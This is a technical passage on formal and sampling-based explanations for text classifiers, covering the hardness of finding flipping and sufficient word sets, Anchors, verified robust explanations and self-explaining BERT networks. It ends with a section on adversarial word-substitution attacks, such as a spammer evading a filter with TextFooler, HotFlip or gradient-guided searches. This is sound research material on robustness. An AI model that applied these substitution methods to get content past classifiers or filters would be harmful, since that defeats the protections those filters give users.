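The size of the smallest flipping set is hard to approximate even if the empty text has a different label from the document, which guarantees that a flipping set exists. The proof adapts an argument from *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019). We take the formula classifier, add M filler words to the document, and make the label also change if all the fillers are removed. If some assignment of the formula's d variables makes it true, there is a flipping set of at most d words. Otherwise, the smallest flipping set consists of all M fillers.

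With ten variables and 1,000 fillers, the minimum is therefore either at most 10 or exactly 1,000. An algorithm that guaranteed a set at most 99 times the minimum size would return at most 990 words in the first case and at least 1,000 in the second, so it would solve the satisfiability problem. If M is a high enough power of d, the same argument rules out a guarantee within a factor of n^(1−ε), where n is the number of words in the document and ε is any fixed number above 0. The whole document is at most n times as large as the minimum set, so no polynomial algorithm can guarantee a much better result than returning the whole document.

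*Explain Yourself, Briefly!* proves the same limit for keep-only sufficient sets. For fully sufficient sets in which the other features can take any value within a fixed distance of their original values, the excluded factor is smaller, n^(1/2−ε). When n is 400, for example, the square root of n is only 20. But achieving this smaller factor is Σ₂-hard, so probably no efficient algorithm could do it, even with instant answers to any question in NP.

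### Sets that usually keep the label

A probabilistic sufficient set, unlike a fully sufficient one, only has to preserve the label with probability at least δ when the other features take random values. In the simplest version, each other word is present or absent with equal probability.

In the toy text "superb gripping warm clever but slow", keeping "superb" preserves the positive label unless "slow" is also kept and "gripping", "warm" and "clever" are all removed. That has a 1 in 16 chance of happening, so keeping "superb" preserves the label 93.75 per cent of the time. Keeping "gripping", "warm" and "clever" preserves it only 75 per cent of the time. The probabilities therefore show a difference between two sets that both pass the keep-only test.

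Adding a word to a sufficient set can make it insufficient. If we keep "slow" as well as "superb", the probability falls from 93.75 to 87.5 per cent, so {superb} is sufficient for δ = 0.9 and {superb, slow} isn't. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, give an example where the usual method of dropping one feature at a time fails for this reason. Their three-feature tree outputs "positive" unless exactly one feature is missing. With δ = 5/8, the empty set is sufficient, because five of the eight combinations are positive. But dropping any one feature from the full set lowers the probability to 1/2, so the method stops with all three.

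Arenas and colleagues prove that this problem can make even a minimal set hard to find in a decision tree. For full sufficiency, a minimal set is easy to find in a tree and only the minimum is hard. When δ can be below 1, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find even a minimal set unless P equals NP. They found exceptions, including trees in which switching a feature from absent to present never changes a positive label to negative. For these trees, a minimal set is easy to find for every δ.

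Wäldchen and colleagues show that finding the smallest probabilistic set for a logical circuit is NP^PP-complete when δ is at least 1/2 and below 1. ReLU networks can imitate such circuits. The NP part is the search through possible sets, and the PP part is checking one set, which means deciding whether at least a given share of the possible inputs keep the label. There can be exponentially many inputs to count.

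Sampling makes the check much easier if we only need to distinguish sets that reach δ from those that fall short by more than γ. Wäldchen and colleagues show that (2 × ln 3)/γ² random inputs, rounded up, are enough to give the right answer at least two-thirds of the time. For γ = 0.1, this is 220 inputs, however long the text is. About 1,400 inputs would reduce the risk of error to 1 in 1,000.

But sampling doesn't make the search easier. Even with this tolerance, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the smallest size within a factor of n^(1−ε) unless P equals NP. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (Kozachinskiy, 2023) shows that this also holds for decision trees, where it is NP-hard to distinguish a tree with a very small and very reliable set from one in which even moderately reliable sets contain almost all the features.

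### Explaining the whole classifier can be easier

These results all concern local explanations, each of which explains one decision. A global explanation is a set of features that accounts for the classifier's decisions in general. Bassan and colleagues show in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that averaging over many inputs can remove what makes local sets hard to find.

To measure how sufficient a set S is globally, we draw a random text x and a second random text z that agrees with x on the words in S. The value of S is the probability that both texts get the same label. Suppose a text has probability p of being positive, given its words in S. The two texts then get the same label with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.5 when p is 0.5. If adding one more word to S moves p to either 0.8 or 0.2, with equal chances, this probability rises to 0.68. Adding a word can lower the probability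 for some texts, but it can't lower the average over all texts, so the global value is monotone.

A minimal global set can therefore be found by dropping one feature at a time. If the inputs come from a fixed data set, this takes polynomial time for any classifier that runs in polynomial time. For global sets that change the label, the value is also submodular if the features are independent. The greedy algorithm then returns a set that is larger than the minimum size by a factor that grows at most logarithmically with the number of inputs in the data set. The local values are neither monotone nor submodular, and finding a minimal local set remains NP-hard for neural networks even with a fixed data set.

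Whether global or local sets are easier to find depends on the model. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, studied global sets that determine the label of every possible input. For decision trees, finding the smallest global set is in P, while finding the smallest local set is NP-complete. For linear classifiers, the local problem is in P and the global one is coNP-complete. The global problem is harder there because even a word with a tiny weight belongs in the set if some combination of the other words brings the score close enough to the threshold for that word to decide the label, and such a combination can be hard to find.

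The global results help a developer see which words a classifier uses, but they don't help a web page's owner find out why the page was labelled as adult content, because the average may depend on words the page doesn't contain.

### What hardness does not rule out

The proofs show that, unless P equals NP, any fast algorithm must fail on some classifiers and documents, but not necessarily on the ones people use. The pair classifier and the filler words were designed to be difficult, and a network trained on film reviews may be much easier. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of worst-case analysis and suggest looking for properties that determine how hard a model is to explain in practice. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* also notes that these limits do not directly determine how long heuristic methods take.

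Hardness also describes how quickly the search grows, so it matters little for short texts or very small sets. A text of 100 words has 161,700 sets of three words and 75,287,520 sets of five. At 1,000 tests per second, testing all the sets of three takes less than three minutes, and testing all the sets of five takes about 21 hours. For a text of 1,000 words, testing all the sets of five would take about 260 years. Ramon and colleagues often found one-word sets in short texts, and testing each word once is enough to find those.

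If we can only run the classifier and know nothing about its structure, exhaustive search is unavoidable in the worst case, whether or not P equals NP. A classifier could change its label for exactly one of the 75,287,520 sets of five words and give every other altered text the same score. Each failed test would then rule out only the set tested, so an algorithm might have to try them all. Searches like SEDC are fast because the scores of real classifiers can usually guide them.

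Knowing something about the classifier can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. In the pair classifier, a removal set must include at least one word from every intact pair, so a program can pick an intact pair, try removing each of its words in turn, and repeat with the remaining text. For a set of at most k words, this creates at most 2ᵏ branches. The program can find a pair without looking inside the network by dropping words one at a time, restoring any word whose removal stops the text being classified as positive, until only a pair remains. For a text of 100 words and sets of up to five, this method takes fewer than 3,200 tests, compared with 79,375,495 for a complete search.

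A similarly fast method for small k probably doesn't exist for deep networks in general. Barceló and colleagues prove that, for networks whose weights have a limited number of digits, finding the smallest change remains hard even when k is small, and gets harder as the number of layers grows. Under an assumption similar to P ≠ NP, the search is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six.

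Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *A query-optimal algorithm for finding counterfactuals*, give an algorithm for finding the smallest change that flips the label of a monotone classifier, in which adding a feature can only push the label in one direction. Let d be the number of features, Δ the size of the smallest change, and s the classifier's sensitivity, which is the largest number of features that could each change the label on their own for any one input. A complete search takes on the order of d^Δ tests. Their algorithm takes about s^(cΔ) × log d for some constant c, which is far fewer when s is much smaller than d. They also prove that the exponential dependence on Δ is unavoidable, so large flipping sets can still take many tests to find, even for monotone classifiers.

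The algorithm is fast because it tests inputs that differ from the original in many features at once. Blanc and colleagues prove that a local search, in which every test differs from an earlier one by a single feature, sometimes needs a number of tests proportional to d, even if one change is enough and s is 1. SEDC is a local search, but this particular limit hardly matters for a document, because testing every word once takes only one test per word.

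## Anchor rules and explanations with proof

It is hard to prove that a set of words always preserves a neural network's label, but random samples are enough to estimate how often it does. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) introduced a popular explanation method that uses such estimates to produce short rules of the form "if these words are present, the label is almost always this one". Other researchers obtained a guarantee instead of a high probability by limiting the changes that the guarantee covers.

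### Precision and coverage

A rule A is a set of words from the document D, and it applies to every text that contains all of them. The precision of the rule is the probability that a random variation of the document gets the original label if it keeps the words in A:

prec(A) = P(C(z) = C(D)), where z is a random variation of D that contains every word in A.

The rule is an anchor if its precision is at least a threshold τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.95. An anchor is therefore a probabilistic sufficient set. In their first example, an LSTM labels the sentence "This movie is not bad" positive, and the anchor is {not, bad}. It labels a sentence with "not good" negative, and the anchor is {not, good}. An explanation that lists word weights would give "not" a positive weight in the first sentence, and a reader might wrongly expect "not" to count towards a positive label in the next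 review too.

The table extends the earlier calculation for the toy text "superb gripping warm clever but slow" to other rules. Each word outside the rule again has a 1 in 2 chance of disappearing.

| Words in the rule | Precision |
|---|---|
| "slow" | 0.4375 |
| "but" | 0.5 |
| "gripping", "warm" or "clever" (one of them) | 0.5625 |
| "superb" | 0.9375 |
| "superb" and "slow" | 0.875 |
| "superb" and "but" | 0.9375 |
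| "superb" and one of "gripping", "warm" and "clever" | 1 |

The set {superb} has a precision of 15/16, so it is an anchor at a threshold of 0.90 but not at 0.95, where the rule needs one more word of praise. The three pairs with a precision of 1 are the minimal fully sufficient sets we found earlier.

When several rules pass the threshold, Ribeiro and colleagues prefer the one with the highest coverage, the probability that a rule applies to a random variation of the document. If each word is removed with probability 1/2, a rule with k words has a coverage of 1/2ᵏ, so the shortest rules always have the highest coverage and rules of equal length tie. Coverage can also mean the share of real documents that contain all the words in the rule. {superb, warm} would then have higher coverage than {superb, gripping} if more reviews contained both of its words.

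### How the search works

The search for an anchor builds rules up from nothing:

1. Make a one-word rule from each word in the document.
2. Estimate the precision of these candidates from random variations, and keep the ten best.
3. Check which of the ten reach the threshold, and record the one with the highest coverage.
4. Add one more word to each of the ten in every possible way, discard any new rule whose coverage is no higher than that of the recorded anchor, and go back to step 2. Stop when no candidates are left.

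Keeping several candidates at each step is called beam search. Ribeiro and colleagues chose it because a greedy search, which keeps only one candidate, can't undo an early mistake. The search always ends, since a rule that contains the whole text has a precision of 1.

Each estimate requires running the classifier many times, so the program has to choose how many samples to draw for each candidate. Ribeiro and colleagues treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler looks for the best of several slot machines. Each candidate is a machine, each random variation is one pull, and a pull wins if the label stays the same.

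The anchor method uses the KL-LUCB algorithm, which keeps a confidence interval for the precision of every candidate rule. To find the best one, the algorithm repeatedly picks two candidates, the one with the highest estimated precision and, among the rest, the one whose interval has the highest upper limit, and draws one more sample for each. It stops when the second candidate's upper limit is no more than 0.1 above the first candidate's lower limit. The first candidate's true precision is then within 0.1 of the best with a probability of at least 95 per cent. The version for beam search picks the ten best candidates in a similar way. If a chosen rule's interval still includes the precision threshold, the program continues sampling until the whole interval lies on one side.

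The first kind of decision usually takes far fewer samples than the second. In the toy text, {superb} and {gripping} have precisions of 0.9375 and 0.5625, and about nine samples of each would separate them by two standard errors. Showing with the same confidence that {superb} falls short of 0.95 would take about 1,500 samples. Ribeiro and colleagues report that their explanations took from a few seconds to a few minutes.

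These guarantees apply to each round of the search, not to its result. The best pair of words may contain neither of the best single words, so a beam of ten can miss it in a long text. Even when the search establishes with confidence that a rule is precise, a shorter precise rule may exist.

The method also needs a removal operator, and the one described in the original paper differs from the one in the software. The paper's version replaces words outside the rule with random words of the same part of speech, favoring those with similar embeddings. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022) reports that the official program doesn't offer this option. The program inserts the placeholder "UNK" by default, and users can choose to fill the gaps with BERT instead. Two people who report "the anchor" of a text may therefore have measured different things.

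### Which words end up in an anchor

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, who later developed FRED, studied whether anchors contain the right words when the classifier is simple enough that the right words are known. They analysed an idealised version of the method that examines every possible rule. It keeps the rules that reach the threshold, then the shortest of those, then the most precise, and breaks any remaining tie at random. The classifier has two labels and receives word counts, with more weight on rare words. "UNK" is not in its vocabulary, so replacing a word with "UNK" has the same effect as deleting it. They prove that the program's sampling procedure is equivalent to replacing each occurrence of a word outside the rule with probability 1/2, as in the toy calculation.

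For a linear classifier with constant b, we can approximate the precision without sampling. Suppose each word occurs once and word i contributes cᵢ to the score. Outside the rule, it contributes cᵢ half the time and nothing otherwise, which gives an average of cᵢ/2 and a variance of cᵢ²/4. The score of a random variation then has

mean μ = b + (sum of cᵢ inside the rule) + ½ × (sum of cᵢ outside it)

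standard deviation σ = ½ × √(sum of cᵢ² outside the rule).

If the text has many words, the score roughly follows a normal distribution, so the precision is about Φ(μ/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. For {superb} in the toy text, μ is 2 and σ is 1.32, so the estimate is 0.935. The exact precision is 0.9375.

Lopardo and colleagues prove only a very loose limit on the error of this approximation. Even if all the words had equal weights, the limit would fall below 0.05 only for texts with more than 20,000 distinct words. The reason to use the formula on ordinary documents is that it fitted well in their experiments, including on short texts.

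Under the same formula, adding a word with contribution c to the rule raises the mean by c/2 and lowers the variance by c²/4, so words with large positive contributions are the most worth keeping. Lopardo and colleagues prove that, under this approximation, the idealised method chooses only words that support the label and takes them in order of contribution. The proof requires the constant to be greater than minus half the document's score. The toy text doesn't meet this condition, because its constant is −3.5 and minus half its score is −1.75, but it would with a constant of −0.5.

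For a linear classifier, SEDC removes words in the same order, so anchors and flipping sets tend to begin with the same words. They can still differ in size. With a constant of −0.5, "superb" alone has a precision of 1, while the smallest flipping set has three words.

"Gripping" alone also has a precision of 1 in that case. When a classifier is confident, many short rules pass the threshold, so the choice among them reveals little about the classifier. Lopardo and colleagues measured this with logistic regression models on three sets of reviews. They compared each anchor with the same number of top-ranked words, dividing the number of words the two lists shared by the number of distinct words across them.

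| Documents | Restaurants | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| All those classified as positive | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Those with a probability below 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

The overlap was much lower when the sample included easy documents. Lopardo and colleagues attribute this to the official program, which picks one of the shortest rules more or less at random instead of searching for the most precise one. So when the program is run on a glowing review, the words left out of the anchor didn't necessarily matter less than the words in it.

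A similar pattern appeared in feed-forward neural networks with 3, 10 and 20 layers. The comparison replaced the linear weight with the rate at which the score changes when one word's feature changes slightly, multiplied by the word's rarity. The overlap between the anchors and the top words averaged 0.45 to 0.76 for all documents, and 0.68 to 0.83 for those with a probability below 0.75. This suggests a faster way to get similar explanations for networks whose internals are accessible. But these networks took weighted word counts as input, so the result may not carry over to transformers.

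Repetition can make an important word vanish from an anchor. Suppose a classifier labels a review positive if it contains both "very" and "good". The anchor of "Food is very good!" is then {very, good}. But if "very" occurs five times and "good" once, and only "good" is held fixed, the label changes only when all five occurrences of "very" are removed, which has a probability of 1/32. {good} therefore has a precision of 0.969, which passes the threshold of 0.95, and "very" drops out of the anchor. With four occurrences, the precision would be 0.9375 and "very" would stay. Lopardo and colleagues ran the official program 100 times in each case and found that "very" disappeared from most anchors once it occurred five times. LIME would not have this problem because it removes all occurrences of a word together.

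The idealised method never includes a word in an anchor if the word has no effect on the classifier's output. The official program can include one because it estimates precision from samples, and chance variation in the samples may look like a real difference.

### Rules that contradict each other

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that two anchors with different labels can apply to the same text. They think this is unlikely because each rule has high precision, and they suggest raising the precision threshold if it happens.

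The toy classifier shows why that may not help. It labels "superb but slow" negative, with a score of −0.5. If we keep "slow", the text stays negative with or without "superb", so {slow} has a precision of 1. But "superb gripping warm clever but slow" also contains "slow", and its label is positive. No precision threshold would exclude {slow}, because precision is measured on variations of the shorter text, which never contain "gripping", "warm" or "clever".

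An anchor's precision therefore describes the texts that the sampling procedure can produce from one document. Ribeiro and colleagues tested how well anchors carried over to new cases by simulating users who applied them to unseen rows of three data tables. Average precision was between 93.4 and 99.7 per cent for the nine combinations of table and model. For tables, they drew the variations from real data, so new rows should resemble the samples, but a new film review may look nothing like an old one with a few words replaced. In a study with 26 students, anchors did help participants predict a model's behaviour, including its answers to questions about images.

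Another difficulty is that documents near the decision boundary can have very long anchors. If almost any change alters the label, the anchor has to contain nearly everything. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example in which a model predicts a person's income with a probability of 0.57, and the anchor has nine conditions. They suggest that a list of weights may be more informative in such cases.

### Proof against small changes

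A precision of 0.95 allows one variation in twenty to change the label, and an attacker needs only one. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues, 2021) therefore requires the label to stay the same under every allowed change to the other words. This is the same as full sufficiency, except that it limits how much each of those words can change.

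The changes take place in embedding space. For each word w with embedding x_w, let B(w) be the set of vectors that may replace x_w. A set of words E is a robust explanation if the label stays the same whenever the words in E keep their embeddings and every other word w takes any vector in B(w). La Malfa and colleagues consider two choices for B(w):

- An ε-ball contains every vector within a distance ε of x_w.
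- A nearest-neighbour box is the smallest box that contains the embeddings of the k words closest to w.

Suppose embeddings have two dimensions, a word is at (0.2, 0.7), and its nearest neighbours are at (0.1, 0.9) and (0.4, 0.6). The box runs from 0.1 to 0.4 in the first dimension and from 0.6 to 0.9 in the second. It contains both neighbours, but also points such as (0.4, 0.9) that may not be the embedding of any word.

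Without a limit on how far word vectors can move, the explanation would usually be the whole text. Embedding space is continuous and unbounded, so if a network responds to a word at all, moving that word's vector far enough will often outweigh the rest of the text. Each word can then change the label by itself, so the explanation has to include them all. For the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings", one of La Malfa and colleagues' networks already needed every word when ε was 0.1. The problem is less severe if only real words can be substituted, because a vocabulary is finite. In the toy example, where any of the classifier's six words can be a replacement, keeping three words is enough to guarantee the label.

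The choice of ε therefore largely determines the size of the explanation. If we treat each toy word's weight as a one-dimensional embedding, moving one word lowers the score by at most ε. The full text scores 3.5, so the label cannot change as long as ε times the number of free words is below 3.5. When ε is 0.5, every word can move and the explanation is empty. When ε is 1, three words must stay fixed, and when ε is 3.5, all six must.

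With ε equal to 1, any three words are enough, even "warm", "but" and "slow". A free word can lower the score by the same amount whatever it contributed originally. Robust explanations thus measure how sensitive the classifier is to changes in a word, not how strongly the word supports the label.

### Costs and protected words

To choose among robust explanations, La Malfa and colleagues give each word a positive penalty and look for the explanation with the lowest total, which they call an optimal robust explanation. If all words have the same penalty, this is a robust explanation with the fewest words. A user who doesn't want "the" and "of" in explanations could give those words higher penalties.

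Costs can also show whether a decision depends on words that should be irrelevant, such as a director's name. If each of these protected words costs more than all the ordinary words together, the search includes one only when no robust explanation can be built from the ordinary words alone. In that case, changing the protected words within their boxes can change the label, and La Malfa and colleagues call the decision biased.

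They found such decisions in reviews that mentioned proper names, but the result depends on the size of the boxes. For a sentence about Salma Hayek and Julie Taymor, each box covered 375 neighbouring words. A box that wide may contain vectors that don't resemble a name, so this is weaker evidence of bias than a label that changes when one name is replaced with another.

Robust explanations can also help with debugging. One network labelled "This one is not nearly as dreadful as expected" as negative, and the explanation contained "not" and "dreadful". The network had apparently treated both words as evidence for the negative label, even though "not" reverses "dreadful" here.

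### Finding the cheapest set

Both algorithms from La Malfa and colleagues rely on a verifier, a program that takes a network, a range of inputs and an unwanted output. It either proves that no input in the range produces that output or returns one that does, called a counterexample. To check a set E, we hold its words fixed, let the others move within their boxes and use the verifier to test whether the label can change. La Malfa and colleagues used Marabou, which was fast for fully connected networks, and Neurify, which was more efficient for convolutional ones.

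The hitting-set algorithm uses the duality between sufficient and contrastive sets. Every counterexample gives a set of words whose movement changed the label, and a robust explanation must contain at least one of those words. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Find the cheapest set E that contains a word from every counterexample so far.
2. Ask the verifier whether E is robust. If it is, return E.
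3. Otherwise, add the words that moved in the new counterexample to the collection.

The first robust set it finds is optimal. Every robust explanation has to hit all the counterexamples, so none can have a lower cost than the minimum-cost set that hits them.

For example, let any vocabulary word replace the free words of the toy text. The algorithm starts with the empty set, and the verifier might answer by changing "superb" to "slow". The search could then continue as follows:

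| Set to check | Words changed to "slow" | Resulting score |
|---|---|---|
| {} | superb | −1.5 |
| {superb} | gripping, warm | −1.5 |
| {superb, gripping} | warm, clever | −0.5 |
| {superb, warm} | gripping, but | −0.5 |
| {superb, gripping, warm} | no change works | |

Five calls to the verifier are enough here because each counterexample changes only one or two words. If the first had changed every word, any single word would have hit it, so it would have ruled out very little. La Malfa and colleagues therefore added a routine that searches for counterexamples with few changed words before calling the verifier again. For the text "insanely hilarious!", the routine cut the time from 88 to 9 seconds. Without it, the algorithm didn't finish within two hours for three of their five illustrative texts.

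The second algorithm looks for the set of words with the greatest total weight that can all vary at once without changing the label. The words left over are the optimal explanation, which logicians call a minimum satisfying assignment. For each word, the algorithm tries one branch where the word is free to vary and one where it stays fixed. It abandons a branch as soon as the verifier finds a change of label or the words not yet considered can't improve on the best set so far.

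Neither algorithm is always faster. On "This one is not nearly as dreadful as expected", the improved hitting-set algorithm took 10 seconds and the second algorithm took 0.4. On a tweet asking someone to write back, they took 159 and 931 seconds respectively. Both slow down sharply as ε, the distance words can move, increases. When ε rose from 0.01 to 0.1, the average time rose from 64 to 3,563 seconds for the hitting-set algorithm and from 8 to 2,540 seconds for the second.

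### How anchors fare when a verifier checks them

La Malfa and colleagues used their verifiers to test anchors on film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) and on tweets. A language model generated the variations for the anchors. The boxes covered 15 neighbours for the fully connected networks and 25 for the convolutional ones.

| Network and data | Average precision | Robust anchors |
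|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, SST | 0.996 | 12.5% |
| Fully connected, Twitter | 0.975 | 7.5% |
| Convolutional, SST | 0.995 | 0% |
| Convolutional, Twitter | 0.971 | 5.4% |

The two columns are compatible because precision is an average over possible texts, while robustness requires every one of them to keep the same label. Suppose 20 words lie outside an anchor, and each can stay the same or be replaced by one of 15 others. This gives 16²⁰, or about 10²⁴, possible texts. If all are equally likely, a precision of 0.996 still leaves about 5 × 10²¹ texts with a different label.

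La Malfa and colleagues expected precise anchors to do better, because a language model can substitute a far wider range of words than the 15 or 25 nearest. But the language model produces only real words, while a box also contains the vectors between them. An anchor can therefore fail the test even if every real substitution preserves the label, so the percentages probably overstate how often someone could make an anchor fail by rewriting the text. They also come from only 40 texts per data set. If each text gave one anchor, the 12.5 per cent for SST is five anchors.

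La Malfa and colleagues point out that anchors were never meant to provide this guarantee. They suggest repairing an anchor by searching for the shortest robust explanation that includes all its words. In the toy text, {superb, gripping} has a precision of 1 when words can only disappear, but it isn't robust when any vocabulary word may replace them. Adding "warm" or "clever" repairs it. Because the repair keeps every word of the original anchor, including any that were there by chance, the result may be longer than an optimal explanation found from scratch.

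### Verified explanations for larger networks

The networks in these experiments had at most six layers and 20,000 parameters. La Malfa and colleagues gave each word's embedding only five dimensions so that the verifiers could process the networks. BERT's smaller version has about 110 million parameters and 768 dimensions per token.

Most later methods search for a minimal set rather than a minimum one. Huang and Marques-Silva note that older logical methods could explain only networks with a few tens of ReLU units. Their method works with any tool that can find label changes within a fixed distance of the input. It starts with the full set of features and tries to free them one at a time, so it calls the tool at most once per feature. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) also searches for minimal sufficient sets through a series of queries to a verifier.

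The result depends on the order in which the program frees the features. In the toy text, where any vocabulary word can replace a freed word, freeing "slow", "but" and "clever" first leaves {superb, gripping, warm}. Freeing "gripping" first leaves {superb, warm, clever, but}, which is also minimal but has four words. Bassan and Katz reduce the risk of ending with a larger set by using a rough importance score to free the least important features first.

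*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) avoids a fixed order. It computes bounds on the network's output, which is faster than an exact proof, and uses them to discard irrelevant features. The bounds can be too loose, so the method may keep a feature that it could have discarded. *FAME* therefore also estimates how far the result could be from a minimal set. It reports smaller explanations and shorter running times than an earlier method, VeriX+, on medium and large networks. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) reports verified explanations for networks with hundreds of thousands of nonlinear units, up from a few tens.

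There appears to be no published method yet that produces verified explanations for a transformer of BERT's size, the kind of classifier most people now use for text. Size is part of the difficulty, but attention also makes tight bounds harder to compute. Each layer of a ReLU network multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, whereas attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input. Longer texts also need more calls to the verifier, and each call becomes harder as more words are allowed to vary.

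### Networks that choose their own sufficient words

Training a network to select its own sufficient words, the approach mentioned earlier, does work with BERT. The network in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* has a second output that gives each token a number between 0 and 1. The tokens whose numbers reach a threshold form the explanation. During training, the network classifies each text twice, first in full and then with the other tokens replaced. The training procedure minimises the sum

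prediction loss + λ × faithfulness loss + ξ × size loss.

The prediction loss penalises wrong labels. The faithfulness loss penalises a different label on the second pass. The size loss is the sum of the numbers in the second output, and without it the network could select everything. A larger ξ gives shorter explanations that fail more often.

The experiments used IMDB film reviews and SNLI, a set of sentence pairs where the task is to decide how the second relates to the first. One version of the network trained with mask tokens as replacements and the other with random tokens. The table compares both versions with anchors and sufficient input subsets for ordinary BERT classifiers. "Mask test" and "random test" give the percentage of texts whose selected words were sufficient under each kind of replacement.

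| Method | IMDB: share of text | Mask test | Random test | SNLI: share of text | Mask test | Random test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 1.1 | 39.6 | 89.1 | 10.0 | 40.2 | 35.2 |
| Sufficient input subsets | 22.6 | 97.9 | 89.0 | 12.7 | 49.3 | 44.8 |
| Trained with mask tokens | 29.0 | 98.1 | – | 39.0 | 95.9 | – |
| Trained with random tokens | 49.7 | – | 95.7 | 53.7 | – | 95.4 |

The trained networks took about a thousandth of a second per text. Sufficient input subsets took 15 seconds on IMDB and 23 on SNLI. Anchors took 22 seconds on IMDB and 95 on SNLI, and the anchor search did not finish within ten minutes for a fifth of the IMDB reviews. Training for explanations lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in every case.

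However, the selected sets are large. With random replacements, they contain about half of the text. On IMDB, sufficient input subsets did almost as well in the mask test with fewer words, so the main benefit of training there is speed. The advantage of training is much greater on SNLI, but the comparison favours the trained networks because, unlike the ordinary classifiers, they had seen thousands of partly masked texts before the test.

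The anchor results on SNLI also show how much precision depends on the removal operator. The search is designed to find rules that preserve the label in at least 95 per cent of the variations it generates, but only about a third of the anchors were sufficient when random tokens replaced the removed words.

A trained network doesn't prove that its words are sufficient either. For images, one version of the training uses an adversarial attack to look for the most damaging changes, but such changes can exist even when the attack fails to find them. For text, the experiments tried only mask tokens and random tokens as replacements, which are poor ways to find the few replacements that would change the label.

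## Adversarial word substitution

Like someone looking for a flipping set, a spammer trying to get past a filter wants to change a text's label by changing a few words. But the spammer can replace words as well as delete them, and the message must still mean the same to its readers. The altered text is an adversarial example, an input that the classifier mislabels although a person would label it as before.

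Let the document be the words w₁, …, wₙ, and let R(i) be the set of words allowed in position i, including wᵢ itself. The substitution problem is to find a text v₁, …, vₙ that

minimises the number of positions where vᵢ ≠ wᵢ

subject to vᵢ ∈ R(i) for every i, and C(v₁ … vₙ) ≠ C(w₁ … wₙ).

Removal is the special case in which R(i) contains only wᵢ and "nothing", with each occurrence of a word counted separately. Replacing words can change the label when removing them does not, and sometimes one replacement is enough. Suppose the toy vocabulary also contains "dull", with a weight of −2. Removing "gripping" from "superb gripping warm clever but slow" lowers the score from 3.5 to 1.5, so the text stays positive. Replacing it with "dull" lowers the score to −0.5, which makes the text negative.

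An attacker who has to preserve the meaning can't use "dull". Suppose the only allowed replacements are "great" (+3) for "superb", "exciting" (+1) for "gripping", "tepid" (−1) for "warm" and "cunning" (0) for "clever". Replacing "warm" lowers the score by 2, and each of the others lowers it by 1. The attacker must now change at least three words, including "warm", whereas deleting "superb" alone was enough. An attack therefore finds the words whose allowed replacements lower the score most, and those words may contribute little to the label.

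For a linear classifier with two labels, we can solve the problem by replacing words in order of the largest fall in score that an allowed replacement causes, starting with the largest. The optimality proof for SEDC carries over unchanged. For classifiers in general, *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proves that a closely related problem is NP-hard. In that problem, the number of words that may change is fixed, and the goal is the highest score for a target label. The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers in a given list add up to exactly W. Each word contributes its number if it stays and 0 if an attacker replaces it, and the score is highest when the total is W. Since a replaced word contributes 0, the same proof covers removal by zeroing.

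### How attacks choose words and replacements

Attacking a text classifier by word substitution requires choosing which words to change and what to replace them with. Alzantot and colleagues (2018) made both choices together with a genetic algorithm. It keeps a population of altered texts, favours those with the highest scores for the wrong label, combines them, and replaces further words with close neighbours in embedding space. TextFooler (2020) makes the choices separately, first ranking the words by how much deleting each one lowers the score for the original label, then working down the list and trying synonyms.

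TextFooler's ranking step is thus the first round of a search for flipping sets. In the toy text, it ranks "superb" first, "gripping" second, and "warm" and "clever" tied for third, although "warm" has the most damaging replacement. With the four replacements above, the attack changes three words if it tries "warm" before "clever", and four otherwise.

Attackers who can see inside the network can use its gradient, which gives the rate at which the score changes as each word's embedding moves. If gᵢ is the gradient at position i and e(v) is the embedding of v, replacing wᵢ with v changes the score by approximately

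gᵢ · (e(v) − e(wᵢ)).

One gradient calculation therefore estimates the effect of substituting each word in the vocabulary at every position. Lei and colleagues point out that if these estimates were exact, the effects of several replacements would add up, and sorting them would solve the problem. The estimates are often poor because the embeddings of synonyms can be far apart and the slopes of ReLU units change abruptly.

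HotFlip, a gradient-based attack from 2018, uses such estimates to guide a beam search. McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, compared it with CLOSS, a method designed for explanation, as a way to explain BERT's classifications. HotFlip can choose any word in the vocabulary, while CLOSS is limited to words that are plausible in context according to a language model. Both could change up to 30 per cent of the tokens. On sentences from film reviews, HotFlip changed the label in 63 per cent of cases and CLOSS in 96 per cent. HotFlip could have chosen any solution that CLOSS found, so it missed one in at least 33 per cent of cases. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that no small substitution would change a text's label.

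Lei and colleagues combine gradients with actual scores. In each round, their algorithm picks the five words with the largest gradients, tries combinations of their allowed replacements, and keeps the text with the highest score for the target label. They compared it with a greedy search that makes one replacement at a time, chosen by score, and with a method that uses only gradient estimates. The classifier was a convolutional network, and each method could replace up to 20 per cent of the words. The table gives the percentage of texts whose label changed.

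| Data set | One word at a time | Gradient estimates only | Five words at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real and fake news | 28.4 | 12.8 | 45.4 |
| Email | 24.9 | 3.4 | 45.3 |
| Yelp reviews | 45.0 | 9.1 | 55.9 |

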